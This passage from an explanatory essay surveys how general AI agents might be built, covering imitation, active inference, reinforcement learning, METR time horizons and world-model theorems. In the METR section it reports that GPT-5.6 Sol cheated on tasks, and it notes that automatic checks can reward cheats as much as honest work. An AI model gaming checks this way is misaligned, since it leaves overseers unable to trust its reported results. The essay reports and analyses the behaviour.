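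Both failures would remain even if prediction were perfect. A larger model trained on more of the same records would only reproduce the misleading pattern more exactly. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. The learner acts, an expert then reveals what they would have done in that position, and the loss depends on the probability the learner had given to the expert's action. The game continues from the learner's own action, so the learner cannot mistake its choices for an expert's. But this requires an expert throughout training. Recordings cannot replace one, because once the learner departs from what the expert did, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning only from recordings.

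### Counting only observations as evidence

Ortega returned to the problem in 2026 with an agent built on Solomonoff induction, the weighted average over all programs. Each program *p* now generates whole histories of interaction, including both the actions *a* and the observations *o*. After *t* steps, the agent's weight on a program is proportional to

$$2^{-|p|}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k \mid \text{history}, a_k)$$

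The product contains a factor for every observation but none for actions, so a program gains weight by predicting how the world responds to the agent's actions, not by predicting the actions themselves. Brains may follow a similar rule. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that the motor system sends a copy of its commands to the senses, which would explain why people cannot tickle themselves.

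To act, the agent draws one program at random according to the current weights and does what that program would do. This is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling. While several programs remain plausible, the agent tries out the behaviour of each, so it explores without a separate instruction to explore. Its behaviour becomes more consistent as evidence accumulates.

If an agent's own actions don't count as evidence, it can't distinguish between two programs that predict the same responses from the world but recommend different actions. It would learn how the world works without learning what to do. Ortega's solution is to have the world demonstrate what to do. The setup is like an endless worksheet in which a coin toss decides whether the world fills in each blank or leaves it to the agent. The world's answers are observations, so they count as evidence. The agent can't tell in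 advance who will fill in the next blank, so it has to use the same forecast whether it is about to watch or to act.

Under these conditions, Ortega proves a limit on how far the agent can stray. Let *D*<sub>t</sub> be the divergence between the agent's choice at its *t*-th blank and what the world would have written there. If the program that describes the world is |*p*| bits long, then

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}[D_t] \;\le\; r\,|p|\ln 2$$

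where *r* is the greatest odds of a blank going to the agent rather than to the world. Take a world with a 1,000-bit program in which the agent fills one blank in four. The odds are 1 to 3, so the total divergence over an unlimited future is at most 231. If every blank has a single right answer, the expected number of wrong answers is also at most 231. If the agent fills three blanks in four and sees fewer demonstrations, the limit rises to 2,079. The proof starts from Solomonoff's bound on total loss, which covers the blanks that the world fills, and the coin toss extends it to the blanks that the agent fills.

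The theorem covers any rule that a program can compute, including rules that differ from one kind of prompt to another. Maximising a reward is one such rule, so Ortega regards reward as optional. The result is probably the best theoretical case that imitation can lead to general competence, but it makes demanding assumptions about the coin toss. The toss must not depend on the answer the world would have given, so a teacher who demonstrates only the easy cases would break this condition. The agent must also be unable to detect whether it is about to watch or to act, unlike a learner driver who behaves differently once the instructor leaves the car. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the agent is an ideal that no computer can run, and its guarantee is weak if the world's program is long.

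Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent converges on what the world would have produced. Ortega states that this guarantees neither high reward nor safety. It also does not guarantee unity, because an agent that learns one rule for contracts and another for computer code will apply each in its own domain. Its goals will be consistent across the two only if the demonstrations were.

### Acting to make predictions come true

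In active inference, an agent acts to make its own predictions come true, rather than to copy an expert. The idea comes from predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy that Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) review in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this from brains to anything that keeps itself alive, though researchers still disagree about how closely the principle and predictive processing are related.

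The agent has a generative model, which gives probabilities for hidden states of the world *s* and for the observations *o* that they produce. It also has a current belief *q*(*s*). Variational free energy measures how badly the belief and the model fit an observation. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives it in two equivalent forms:

$$F = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)] - \ln p(o) = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(o \mid s)]$$

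In the first form, the divergence measures how far the belief is from the correct one, and −ln *p*(*o*) is the surprise, the same logarithmic loss that language models are trained to minimise. The correct belief is usually too hard to compute directly. The second form doesn't require it, because it subtracts how well the belief explains the observation from how far the belief has moved from its starting point.

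For planning, the agent needs a measure for observations that it has not yet made. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, show that expected free energy combines two considerations. In the form that practical systems commonly use, the score for an action *a* is

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde p(o)] \;-\; \text{expected information gain}$$

Here *p̃*(*o*) is the preference distribution, which gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to make. Information gain is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Lower scores are better, so the agent favours actions that lead to preferred observations and actions it expects to learn from.

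A hungry animal is in its den, and fruit is equally likely to be behind the left bush or the right one. The animal hears birds on the left, which happens 80% of the time when the fruit is on the left and 20% of the time when it is on the right. If the animal left its belief at 50–50, its variational free energy would be 0.92. Moving the belief to 80–20 lowers it to 0.69. This change of belief is perception. No further change can lower the free energy, because the remaining 0.69 is the surprise of hearing the birds.

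The animal then compares its options. Its preference distribution gives 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry.

| Action | Cost of missing its preferences | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the den | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Search the left bush | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Search the right bush | 1.86 | 0.50 | 1.36 |

The agent searches the left bush, finds fruit or doesn't, updates its belief, and repeats the cycle. Searching the right bush would be equally informative, so the agent's preferences determine which bush it searches.

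The animal avoids self-delusion because it does not treat its own decision to go left as evidence that there is fruit on the left. This depends on a model of what each action leads to. *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation* objects that predictive coding, a proposal for how neurons might reduce prediction error, often lacks such a model. A network can regenerate an image from a few internal numbers without having learned what would happen if someone moved an object in the scene.

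### An implemented agent

Most active inference agents have handled small tasks with models that researchers built by hand for each task. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of the same name that learns ten simple video games from their pixels. It divides the screen into objects, sorts them into types and describes their movement with a growing library of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. It also learns how objects affect one another and when rewards occur. The agent updates its model after each frame without gradient descent. It adds a new component to the model when the existing ones explain a frame poorly, and every 500 frames it merges redundant components. It chooses actions by simulating possible futures and scoring them by expected reward and information gain.

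The researchers gave AXIOM 10,000 steps in each game and compared it with two reinforcement learning systems known for learning from little data, BBF and DreamerV3. The table gives average total rewards over ten runs for five of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
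| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |

AXIOM had the highest average score of the three systems in six of the ten games, tied for the best in two and came last in two. It used at most 1.6 million adjustable numbers, against 420 million for DreamerV3. When the researchers changed the colours of objects halfway through a game, AXIOM's score dipped and then recovered. This is good evidence of quick learning, one of the marks of fluid agency. But the other two systems improved with more practice in the games where they had seemed no better than random.

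AXIOM is weaker evidence for active inference as such. It starts with the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, which fits the games well. The researchers acknowledge that having to engineer this knowledge themselves is a limitation. Information gain, which most distinguishes the method from ordinary reward-seeking, usually didn't help. Average reward was higher without it in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. The researchers explain that curiosity drew the agent towards situations that were informative but lowered its reward. In a game that lasts only 10,000 steps, the agent may have too little time to benefit from what it learns.

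### The dark room

An old objection to theories of this kind is that an agent that only minimises prediction error would stay in a dark, quiet room. Sun and Firestone give a modern version in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), arguing that an agent can "hack" this goal by moving somewhere highly predictable. Real animals leave such places because they get bored and hungry.

The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable a situation is in general from how improbable it is for a particular kind of creature. A dark room is very predictable, but a creature whose model predicts that it will be well fed and hydrated will soon be in an improbable state there. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a dark room might be an expected state for a bat. Similarly,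 the hungry animal can accurately forecast that it will stay hungry in the den, yet staying still has the worst score in the table.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely instead on curiosity in *Curious Inferences*. They point out that an agent that minimises free energy over a sequence of future steps will have a drive to gain information, so nobody has to add one by hand. This works even for an animal with no preference between being fed and being hungry. Staying in the den would then score 0.69 and searching either bush 0.19, where lower is better, so the animal would go out to learn where the fruit is. Once it knew, it would have no more information to gain, and only a preference could give it a reason to go out again.

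### Goals under another name

The reply to the dark-room objection therefore depends on the preference distribution, and critics ask whether that distribution is a prediction at all. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* bases this complaint on the philosophical distinction of direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it. If a single model's predictions have to serve as both beliefs and desires, something must determine which predictions the agent revises to fit the evidence and which it acts to fulfil.

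Suppose the hungry animal's preferences really were forecasts learned from experience. After a long famine, it would assign a probability of 0.1 to being fed and 0.9 to being hungry. Staying in the den would now score 0.11 and searching the left bush 1.36. The animal would choose the lower score, stay in the den and starve, even though its predictions were accurate. It would survive only if its expectation of food persisted however much evidence there was against it. A state that motivates action and doesn't change with evidence is what most people call a desire.

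Defenders accept much of this and try to explain where the resistance comes from. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that goals are predictions with high precision, meaning that the brain weights them heavily against contrary signals. Some, such as those about blood sugar, are innate, while others come from habit or other people. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, similarly speak of "first priors", predictions that take priority over the rest. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call this strategy a bias towards optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* finds that label unhelpful, even though it is sympathetic to the free-energy principle. An agent that sought out dark rooms would also be "optimistically" expecting its usual state, so optimism can't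 explain why another agent leaves.

These replies may be right about how brains store goals, but they don't show that goals come from prediction. The mathematics doesn't show this either. Da Costa and colleagues show that any reward-seeking agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with suitable preferences. A framework that can describe so many agents does little to predict which goals any of them will have. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) themselves call the underlying description of self-organising systems "somewhat tautological" and say that its practical use comes from specifying preferred states as priors. They still distinguish it from reinforcement learning, because free energy scores an agent's beliefs, including its uncertainty, whereas reward scores only states of the world. That is a reason to expect better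 exploration, but it doesn't explain where the preferences come from. In AXIOM's case, they came from the reward signal of each game.

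## What optimising for reward adds

A model that copies experts gets no practice dealing with its own mistakes, and active inference does not specify where an agent's preferences come from. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems. The model makes its own attempts at a task. A program or a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

### From attempts to probabilities

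Training usually starts from a pretrained language model, which can already produce plausible attempts. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual setup for mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place. A program compares that answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

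The rule for adjusting the weights is the policy gradient. Let *w* be the weights, π<sub>w</sub>(*a* | *h*) the probability of attempt *a* given prompt *h*, *R*(*a*) its reward, and *J* the average reward over many attempts. Then

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_w}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid h)\big]$$

The gradient on the right is the change in the weights that would make an attempt more probable, and the reward sets the size of that change. The formula doesn't use the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from anything that outputs a number.

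Suppose a model can either work out a multiplication problem, which always gives the right answer, or guess, which never does. It starts by working problems out 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2. The table shows how each attempt changes the score that softmax turns into the probability of working the problem out.

| Attempt | Probability | Reward | Change in score | Change with the average reward subtracted |
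|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work it out | 0.2 | 1 | +0.80 | +0.64 |
| Guess | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Average | | 0.2 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

With the raw reward, one full step after a successful attempt raises the probability of working the problem out from 20% to 55%. Next-token prediction would take the same step if the successful attempt were a training text. Subtracting the average reward doesn't change the average update, but the model now also learns from failures, and the updates vary less. GRPO, a popular algorithm from DeepSeek, estimates the average reward from a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt in the group fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time.

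Training the model on its own attempts can also correct the card-playing mistake from the previous section. A heart seemed the better opening because players who opened with a diamond usually failed to play the two further diamonds they needed. When training starts from random play and uses exact policy-gradient updates, the model at first makes the same mistake, and its share of diamond openings falls from 50% to about 38%. But every win with three diamonds makes the model more likely to play the later diamonds. Once it completes the sequence more than half the time, a diamond becomes the better opening, and the share of diamond openings climbs towards 100%. Real training relies on samples rather than exact updates, so the model could still settle on hearts too early.

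Rewards come from two main sources. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome, for example by running tests on the model's code. The guide calls verifiable rewards the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task checkable wherever possible, because a learned reward is only an approximation and training can exploit its errors. But programs mostly can't check whether an open-ended answer is helpful.

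### One reward in a rich world

Some researchers think reward can do far more than improve an existing predictor. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment.

"Reward is Enough" argues that even a simple goal demands many abilities if the world is complicated enough. To keep hunger down, a squirrel must recognise and handle nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and bluff rivals who might steal them. In another example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and set up a company.

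If all of an agent's abilities serve the same reward, the agent also has to make them work together. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It learned openings, tactics and endgames as parts of one style of play, whereas earlier researchers had struggled to combine separately designed parts. Silver and colleagues don't think prediction alone could achieve this, because a forecast does not determine which action to take. They also doubt that recordings would be enough, because an agent is unlikely to learn how to build a nut harvester from even a large data set of squirrels gathering nuts.

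Critics ask which reward would be enough. Silver and colleagues answer that many different rewards would produce similar abilities, which the pebble example is meant to illustrate. They may be right about abilities, but people might not want the resulting agent. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would get the most reward if nobody cooked. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to the paper, argues against using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can combine several aims with different weights, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

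They also leave the choice of world open, saying that different worlds will produce different forms of intelligence. AlphaZero, for example, did not learn to hold a conversation by playing Go. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) complains that the hypothesis is so vague that it means almost nothing, and that it is supported by repetition instead of specific evidence. The complaint has some force, because whenever a reward-seeking agent is not intelligent, a defender can say that its world was too simple or its learning algorithm too weak.

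The most serious practical problem is how long such learning would take, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about this. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information per attempt. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it carries about 0.011 bits on average, while text provides something to learn at nearly every token. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can also learn by predicting its observations and by watching others. This is sensible, but it makes prediction a large part of the method again. Language models also combine the two, gaining broad knowledge from prediction before they are trained with reward, so their success doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough.

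### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that human data made language models general, but argue that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. A model trained on the thought of 300 years ago, they suggest, might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, but would have needed experiments to go further. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a system that proves theorems. It began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

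They want agents to learn from one lifelong stream of experience and to plan by predicting the effects of their actions. They also want rewards to come from the consequences of those actions, not from an expert's opinion beforehand. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who eats the cake has better evidence. For example, a user who wanted to get fitter could have an assistant whose reward combined heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user could correct the combination if it led to bad advice.

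This programme reflects Sutton's complaint that language models have no goal in the world. A model that predicts a text doesn't affect what comes next in it, and Silver and Sutton object that current systems respond to requests without measuring the results of their responses. The complaint fits pretraining well but coding agents less well, since their reward can depend on whether a program they have changed now runs correctly. But this goal normally ends with the task, and the weights stay fixed after release, so these agents still fall short of lifelong learning.

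Silver and Sutton also wrote that progress from human data was slowing. That claim looks much weaker now, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

### Do errors compound?

An agent that works for days has to take thousands of steps, and LeCun has argued that language models are "doomed" to go wrong over such distances. Suppose each step has a probability *e* of an error that spoils the result. The chance of a flawless run of *n* steps is then

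$$(1-e)^n$$

If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and a 0.7% chance of completing 500. Halving the error rate only doubles the number of steps it can complete with the same chance of success.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes errors are independent and impossible to recover from. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. An error rate of 1% means an average of one error per 100-step run, but the errors may bunch together. If one run in ten contains ten errors, the other 90% of runs contain none.

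Recovery matters even more. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 20% chance of getting back at each step. It will be on course about 95% of the time (0.20/0.21), whether it lasts 500 steps or 5,000. But some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in ten is permanent, the chance of avoiding all such errors is 61% over 500 steps and 0.7% over 5,000. LeCun's formula therefore still applies to permanent mistakes, which must be rarer for longer tasks to succeed.

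Finished texts give a model little practice in recovering from mistakes, because their writers have usually removed them. The model gets more practice from its own attempts, which contain many mistakes. When it takes a wrong turn, goes back and reaches the right answer, it gets the full reward, and training makes the recovery more likely. But this signal is crude. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that most methods give every token of an attempt the same credit, so the wrong turn gets as much as the recovery. Only averaging over many attempts can separate the two, because wrong turns occur more often in attempts that fail. LeCun prefers to replace token-by-token generation with planning in a learned model of the world.

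### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizons offer a rough test of the compounding argument. The method, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, begins with skilled people doing a set of tasks while METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time, *t*. One way to write this curve is

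$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks. With a horizon of 10 hours and β equal to 1, a model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take people 2.5 hours and on 20% of those that take 40 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the 80% horizon as well, which in this example would be 2.5 hours.

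METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Later estimates come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* |
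| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Faisal |

The last figure reflects METR's update of 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal says the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

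If errors occurred at a constant rate, a 50-minute horizon would imply about a 1.4% chance of a fatal error for each minute the task would take a human. A 40-hour horizon would imply 0.03%. The effective error rate has therefore fallen nearly fiftyfold since early 2025, which undermines the pessimistic conclusion but doesn't refute LeCun's formula. These figures don't show how much of the fall came from making fewer mistakes and how much from correcting them.

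The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But an error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't account for the later growth, which took place on longer tasks.

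GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating makes its time horizon hard to measure. The estimate is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and about 71 hours if it leaves those runs out, and METR regards neither figure as robust. Training on automatic checks may encourage cheating, because a program that checks only the result rewards a successful cheat as much as honest work.

Progress is also weaker where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports results for two of the more open-ended tasks in METR's update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

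Ordinary work also seems harder than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real tasks inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. So a model with a week-long horizon on software tasks can't necessarily replace a colleague for a week.

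### New abilities or existing ones

Reward can make a model more successful without teaching it anything new, if it only makes the model choose its best existing methods more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) looks for new abilities using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, across several model families, training algorithms and types of problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when *k* was large.

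A toy test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the easy problem in 50% of attempts and the hard one in 1%. Training raises the success rate to 95% on the easy problem but lowers it to zero on the hard one, because the model rarely solves the hard problem during training and so rarely earns a reward for it.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 25.5% | 96% |
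| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, training on a stronger model's outputs introduced new patterns of reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count from two mathematics tests in which only 0–1% of problems were solvable by the trained model but not by the base model, with up to 1,024 attempts. It also cites experiments in which spurious rewards reproduced much of the usual gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. A random reward contains no information about the right answer, so any improvement must draw on something the model had already learned.

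However, pass@k can overstate a base model's ability. Answers on the AIME, one of the two tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* guards against lucky guesses by repeating the attempts and reading the solutions, and still concludes that reinforcement learning mainly makes models finish their answers and succeed more reliably, and rarely extends the range of problems they can solve.

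Other researchers think the experiments stopped too soon or used the wrong tasks. In ProRL, a 2025 project, NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems, and reported that it solved some that the base model had failed at every attempt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that such gains come from making simple steps more reliable, which lets a model complete combinations of steps that it could not complete before. Improvements to each step compound, just as errors do in LeCun's argument. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem about six times in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in about 35% of attempts.

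Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the original probability was tiny but not zero. The practical difference, though, is enormous. It also matters for the first mark of general agency, the ability to combine skills, if the steps come from different domains.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) says that training with reward can help to create abilities, but attributes this to search, interaction and new information. AlphaProof fits this description, because the proof checker let it explore far beyond the human proofs it started with. If no attempt at a task ever succeeds, every reward is zero and so is the policy gradient. Training then needs another way to get a first success, such as an easier version of the task, a better search or a human example.

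## Whether general agents need a model of the world

Reinforcement learning can train a policy without training it to predict the effects of its actions. Researchers call such methods model-free. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended the general idea of acting without a model in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again at any moment has little use for an internal model of the room. If Brooks was right, a general agent could do without a world model, and it would hardly matter whether prediction produces one.

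Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, at least in simple environments, an agent cannot be general without a model of the world. If an agent succeeds often enough at a varied set of long tasks, its choices contain the information needed to predict how its environment responds to actions.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always observe the current state. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*, and a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

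A goal is a sequence of sub-goals. Each sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, whether immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can offer alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. On every goal up to a given depth *n*, an agent with a failure rate of δ must have at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance of success. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

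The proof uses either-or goals and depends only on the agent's first move. Suppose a lamp has a faulty switch that works with probability *P*. The agent can raise its left hand, after which it has to light the lamp at most *k* times in ten tries, or raise its right hand, after which it has to light it more than *k* times. It can't influence the switch, so its only decision is which hand to raise, and it does best by picking the more likely result. The table gives the chances if *P* is 0.7.

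| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right hand |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right hand |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left hand |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left hand |

The best agent changes its choice at *k* = 7, and dividing by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7 for *P*. A worse agent gives a rougher estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may pick the less likely result whenever that result is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model from the agent's choices alone.

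Each try takes two sub-goals, one for pressing the switch and one for getting the required result, and raising a hand takes one more. Ten tries therefore make a goal of depth 21. For any depth above 1, the estimate *P̂* satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at a depth of 50 and 0.03 at a depth of 500. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal *P* to within about 0.03 if it kept up that rate to a depth of about 4,500.

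The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at a depth of 500 is 0.002, twice the probability. An agent can therefore be very competent by this standard and contain no information about a one-in-a-thousand accident.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need a model of the world if it must achieve each of its goals with its next step. It only has to know which action is best. For example, it should choose the left door over the right one whether the chances of success are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so we can't work out those chances from its choice.

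To test the procedure, they generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table gives the average error for three of the training amounts.

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
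|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good for agents that did well on average. This is encouraging for applying the result to real systems, which always fail at something. However, these agents chose their actions by planning with a model they had learned from the random steps. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover an existing model, and provides no evidence that a model arises in an agent built without one.

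### What "contain" means

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right move for every goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions as well as a planner would.

The theorem also covers new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting fluidly to a changed environment often takes more knowledge, because the agent must know which parts of the environment causally affect which others, as with the sprinkler and the season.

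The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Random choices make the estimates less accurate. With *P* at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error bound at a depth of 501 rises from 0.03 to about 0.05. The failure rate must also stay below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to decide which hand to raise would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

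The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose every room in a building looks the same to a robot. According to the extended theorem, the robot's choices must still reveal how the rooms connect. This is possible because the goals refer to the true rooms and have no time limit. Only the robot's first choice requires knowledge; after that, it can achieve the goals by wandering at random, without noticing when it has succeeded. Cifuentes acknowledges that if goals referred to what the robot can see, it might need no model of the true rooms at all, and that a penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result. For agents that work from partial information, as nearly all real ones do, the need for a world model is still largely an open question.

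Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose an ideal agent would rather try for seven successes in a row than for a single failure, but would rather try for the failure than for eight successes in a row. Then *P*<sup>7</sup> is at least 1 − *P* and *P*<sup>8</sup> is at most 1 − *P*, so *P* must lie between about 0.80 and 0.81. We can learn more from these two choices than from the whole table for the lamp. We can therefore learn a good deal about an agent's environment from its choices even if the agent isn't very general.

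### A board inside a network

The theorem doesn't show whether prediction builds world models, because it starts from an agent that is already competent. The best-known evidence that prediction can do so comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves. The network was given only the names of squares, without the board or the rules. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions.

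They then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when it read an untrained transformer. When they altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, the transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the transformer was using the information about the board to predict moves, not just storing it.

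This is a representation of the current state, whereas the theorem concerns the effects of actions. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for both, as well as for video generators and simulators. Zhu also explains how next-token prediction could teach a model the effects of actions. If a text describes a situation and then an action, predicting the rest means predicting the action's consequences. If it describes a situation and a result, predicting the explanation means working out which action led from one to the other.

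### Nearly perfect predictions from a bad map

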